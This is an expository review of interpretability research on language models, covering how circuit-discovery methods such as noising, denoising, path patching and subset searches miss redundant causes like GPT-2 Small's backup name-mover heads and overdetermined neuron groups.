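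One hand-labelled example is enough to prove that a circuit meant to explain the output can omit the origin of an important feature, but not to show how often this happens or whether it happens in the same way in models thousands of times larger.

### Local links and readable graphs

To avoid leaving out such features, one could keep every component that affects any other component in the circuit. In Mueller's example, the resulting circuit contained the number detectors, but also features that respond to numbers inside a particular citation format, apparently because the cluster included many such citations. These features affect the succession feature on these prompts, but they explain little about how the model counts. A graph with every local link would also soon be too large to read.

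Even circuits restricted to effects on the output can have this problem. In a case study of verb agreement, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold so that they would have a manageable number of features to label. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it recovered about a fifth of the difference in performance between the full model and a baseline with everything ablated.

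Mueller suggests that people who want to edit or prune a model may need only the components that affect its output, while those who want to predict its behavior on new inputs should keep at least some local links, giving priority to the ones that most simplify the explanation. He also advises researchers to read each edge as a claim about only the two components it connects, and to remain agnostic about whether components without a direct edge affect each other. Mueller makes an exception for circuits like those of Marks and colleagues, where every edge represents an effect on the output. This is good advice, and more careful than the paper's earlier suggestion to assume that transitivity fails.

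Varied data would help here, as it would with redundant causes. Mueller also recommends testing circuits on held-out data that differ in controlled ways. For the succession feature, one could find the circuit on comma-separated lists and test it on numbered chapters. With more varied prompts, the citation features would probably fall below the threshold, because they would be active on a smaller share of the prompts. But averaging over varied prompts could also remove a feature that is essential on only a few of them.

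### Testing whole paths

Another response is to intervene on a whole chain at once. Mueller notes that researchers who patch a path as a unit should treat it as a single mediator, and that effects may still fail to carry over from one path to another. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) develop this approach for GPT-2 Small in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, arguing that ablating individual edges misses causal relationships that run through a sequence of components. The published version, *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), adds that ordinary circuits also pick up effects unrelated to the skill under study. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) also isolates the effects of paths.

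Chen and colleagues test their selection by removing the chosen paths from the model and comparing the damage with that from removing random paths. This is a sensible control, because removing almost anything from a network does some harm. If removing the chosen paths does more damage, they matter as a group. The comparison doesn't establish that every path in the group matters, or that the group is complete. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the final graphs do not fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

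Path-level testing solves part of Mueller's problem because it measures the effect of a whole chain directly instead of inferring it from the separate links. But in the example where B = A and C = B − A, the path through B has an effect of +1 and the direct path has an effect of −1, so the two cancel. A path-level method would correctly report two strong paths from A to C, and a reader could still wrongly conclude that changing A would change C. Finding the total effect of A on C requires adding up all the paths or patching A itself.

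Researchers can rarely add up the effects along every path. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and a path can go through one head in each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the heads alone. Researchers therefore have to discard most paths before testing any, and if they do this by removing components with small individual effects, they can lose redundant causes.

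## Experiments on redundancy in trained language models

When Mueller wrote the 2024 paper, the known cases of redundancy in language models were cases of preemption, where a backup becomes important only after a researcher removes something else. The best documented case is in GPT-2 Small, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). An example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the model's performance on this task to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads compensated, and the researchers listed eight of those heads as backups.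 Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues themselves described the cutoff for this list as arbitrary, and that only four of the eight behave like name movers.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and by how much that logit dropped when they ablated the layer. On most prompts and in most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, even though ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output, which ought to make the drop at least as large. It was smaller because later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example,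 ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The later MLP layers (blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers) normally lower the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. This second response does not quite fit the story of Suzy and Billy, since no backup takes over, but it also hides part of the ablated layer's contribution.

Neither finding is a case of simultaneous overdetermination, which Mueller conceded nobody had shown in a large language model. In such a case, Mueller writes, a group of components would have the same effect whether all or only some of them were active. To rule out preemption, a researcher would also have to check that removing one component doesn't change the activations of the others.

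### Sorting connections into logic gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, look for redundancy by comparing noising with denoising. They search for a circuit twice, once with each method, and compare the connections, or edges, in the two results. An edge that appears only with noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only with denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears with both belongs to what they call an ADDER gate, where the effects of the inputs add.

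To check these labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. They repeated this 30 times for each receiving component. For AND gates, removing one edge changed the predictions about as much as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two edges had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR edges into a component also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, as one would expect of substitutes.

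These OR gates are the closest the recent experiments come to simultaneous overdetermination. Cutting an edge changes only what one component receives from another, and the remaining inputs keep their activations, so none of them can change to compensate. But the evidence falls short of a demonstration for two reasons. First, the labels are not independent of the test, since an edge is labeled OR partly because noising it alone had little effect. Second, for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits, so two edges whose effects simply add can produce four times the divergence of one. Separating an OR gate from an ADDER gate on this measure therefore requires knowing how close to zero the single-edge effect is and how it compares with the effect of cutting both edges. Measuring the receiving component's own activation would be better.

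Chen and colleagues then used both methods to build combined circuits, and tested each circuit's completeness by removing it from the model. If a circuit contains all the substitutes, the model should do badly without it. They ran the test on three tasks, with three search algorithms and six circuit sizes from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits did noticeably more damage than removing noising circuits of the same size. The gap was largest for the EAP algorithm, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients while every other edge is intact and therefore misses OR gates altogether. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. With 1,000 edges on the IOI task, two noising circuits differed on about 90 more edges than two combined circuits did when the algorithm was EdgePruning, and on about 22 more when it was ACDC.

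Faithfulness, the usual test of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on its own, hardly improved except with EAP. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. But their theory predicts this result, since one edge from each OR gate is enough to keep the gate working. A circuit can therefore score perfectly on faithfulness even if it leaves out all the gates' other edges.

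### Removing the main heads first

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the name movers and their eight backups. Before any ablation, GPT-2 Small scored the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. They then set heads to zero and measured how much this margin shrank.

| Heads removed | Sum of their single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
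| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone caused a drop of about 0.3, but removing both caused a drop almost twice the sum of the two separate drops. For random sets of the same size, the joint drop was close to the sum. With all eleven heads removed, the model still chose the right name on 71% of prompts.

The heads' direct contributions to the margin show that this is mainly preemption. In the intact model, the name movers contribute 2.52 and the backups 0.57. When the name movers are removed, the backups' contribution rises to 1.68. This is not pure preemption, because the backups are already partly active in the intact model. They also account for only about half of the compensation. The contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, slightly more than the backups' increase, so a list of "the backup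 heads" leaves out much of the compensation.

Gong and colleagues also ran the test that the Halpern-Pearl definition requires, removing the name movers while holding the backups at their ordinary outputs. This increased the drop by 0.57 to a total of 0.85, three times what ablation alone had shown.

To find backups without knowing them beforehand, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head changed the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by the increase. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, this took 283 runs over the prompts, far fewer than testing all pairs. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best of the standard attribution scores, which estimate each head's effect in the intact model, reached 0.665,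 where 0.5 is chance. Two other measures taken on the intact model did far better, but both rely on knowing the name movers or how they behave. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96. So the intact model does contain signs of the backups, though not in the heads' individual effects. Ranking by the increase also worked better than ranking by the effect after the name movers were removed, which gave 0.758. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. The average AUC was about 0.40, so the method does not simply pick out heads that respond to any damage.

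An AUC of 0.941 is less impressive when only 8 of the 141 heads are documented backups. The top eight heads include four of these backups, and the top twenty include six. The other four heads in the top eight may be false alarms or backups that Wang and colleagues did not list.

Gong and colleagues also prove that scores based on each component's own activation and effect in the intact model can completely fail to detect a backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it is not, and b is the backup's activation. When q is 1, changing b has no effect on the output and the gradient with respect to b is zero, so these scores can't distinguish the backup from a component connected to nothing. When q is 0, the output is b. This is the strongest form of Mueller's argument about missed backups, although real backups usually leave some trace.

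The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers removed the main induction heads together with ten heads chosen by their method. This always did more damage than removing the main heads with ten random ones. But the attribution score that had reached only 0.665 on the IOI task did slightly better on average, with 6.9 times the damage of the random choice, compared with 6.7 times for the researchers' method. Their method also needs a main component to remove first, so it has no obvious starting point when simultaneous causes all look unimportant.

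### Why noising and denoising rank heads differently

The formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in which a noising effect is a denoising effect plus an interaction, explains why the two methods can rank the same heads so differently. Let Y(r, m) be the logit difference when the rest of the model is in state r and the component in state m, with 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. Noising measures what they call the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE):

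NIE = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

PIE = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

Both compare the component's two states, but against different backgrounds. The difference between them is the interaction, INT:

INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

So NIE = PIE + INT. (Other researchers, following Judea Pearl, use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called PIE here.)

The interaction can be very large. The values are averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, where the altered prompt has new names and no name occurs twice. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144.

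| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 142 | 141 |

Restoring L9H9 in the altered run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Noising it in the original run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels almost nine-tenths of the head's effect. Noising the name mover L9H6 even improves the model's performance, so someone who kept only the 26 heads with the highest noising scores would leave it out.

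Denoising finds the name movers but misses the heads they depend on. Restoring L5H5 has almost no effect, because the other heads in its chain still have their activations from a prompt without a repeated name. A circuit of the 26 heads with the highest denoising scores would leave out eight of the nine duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads.

Taking the top heads from both lists still misses L11H2, which is near the bottom of both because it hurts performance in both backgrounds. Once the name movers are removed, L11H2 helps performance, and its noising effect goes from −0.36 to +0.24. Only an experiment that changes several heads at once can reveal this.

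How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the interaction that depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest of the model, and how curved the later computation is. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ by one word, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.996. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt only swapped the two names, 0.509 when it replaced them all, and 0.15 for the same replacement in the larger GPT-2 Medium. Closely matched prompts therefore make the scores agree more closely, but can also make heads harder to find. With swapped names, noising no longer ranks any of the four induction heads among the top 26.

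Groups of components can interact just as strongly. Noising the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

Redundancy does not always hide causes. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for predicting later years, ablating one MLP layer lowered performance by 0.374, ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The two layers partly overlap in function, but ablating them one at a time would identify both as causes.

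### Do the backup heads take over?

The two 2026 studies of the IOI circuit seem to disagree on this question. Gong and colleagues find that the backups' contribution roughly triples when the name movers are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that three of the four backups that behave like name movers hardly respond when all three name movers are noised. The effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 change by 0.02 or less, while the effect of L10H6 rises by 0.10.

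One possible reason is the method of ablation. Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues substitute activations from the altered prompt. This choice can greatly affect the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the same activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. But the method is probably not the whole explanation, because when Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average activations and with activations from other prompts, the AUC was slightly higher than with zeros.

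The two studies also report different measures. A head's direct contribution is what it adds to the output, while its noising effect includes how later components respond to its loss. The figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues imply that the mean effect of removing one of the eight backups rises from 0.06 to 0.19 once the name movers are gone, and those from Gong and colleagues imply a rise from 0.05 to 0.10. The studies therefore agree that the backups become more important as a group, but the increase is uneven. In the first study, L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four-fifths of it, and neither behaves like a name mover. The three heads that barely respond look more like ordinary contributors that work alongside the name movers.

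### Toy models with and without redundancy

Many existing test models lack the built-in redundancy that Mueller asked for. A tool called Tracr converts short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the results as benchmarks because they know the correct circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found that every interaction was below 0.00001 in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable of a program in its own part of the residual vector, so a patch usually affects only the operations that read that variable, and effects are additive. A method could therefore do very well on these models without being tested on redundant causes.

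Chen and colleagues built a model of the kind Mueller had in mind, though a tiny one. It has two attention heads that each output 1, and it calculates

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is 1 if either head is active and 0 if neither is. With noising, ACDC and EdgePruning each found one of the two heads, and which one depended on the search order or the starting values. EAP found neither. This confirms Mueller's reasoning in a case where the answer is certain, but it does not show that training produces such gates.

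### Every subset of twelve neurons

Mueller considered a full search over subsets necessary in principle, and Yavuz carried one out on groups of neurons small enough to allow it. The test used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz copied neuron activations from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the full question, and counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba". For each question, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons.

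| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each flip it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 |

Intervening on twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the logits and did not check them by having the model write out its answer.

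Additive effects can produce two subsets that have no neuron in common and are each enough to change the answer, the same pattern as Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Suppose the model prefers "Scar" by 3 logits and intervening on any one of six neurons lowers this by slightly more than 1. Any three of them together flip the answer, so the six contain two separate subsets that do, even though testing the neurons one at a time would detect every effect. The measured effects looked largely additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects, with one scaling factor, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, and only about 1% of pairs interacted noticeably. Separate flipping subsets were also more common where the model was less sure. They occurred for 13 of 15 questions with a starting margin below 4 logits and for 4 of 13 above it, though Yavuz chose the 4-logit cutoff after seeing some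 of the data.

The subsets' effects were on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of their parts' effects, so there is some saturation. It is much weaker than in the sigmoid example, where the second neuron added less than 1% to the effect of the first.

The experiment also concerns the wrong outcome. If two groups of neurons overdetermined the answer "Scar", the model would still output "Scar" after a change to either group alone. Here, changing either one is enough to lose that answer, as in an AND gate. The two groups instead overdetermine "Simba", in a run where the experimenter has patched both.

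Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so the search probably excluded fully redundant neurons. A better test for overdetermination would choose neurons for some other reason, such as feeding the same later component. It would then check whether the model keeps its original answer when any one of them is removed but not when all of them are.
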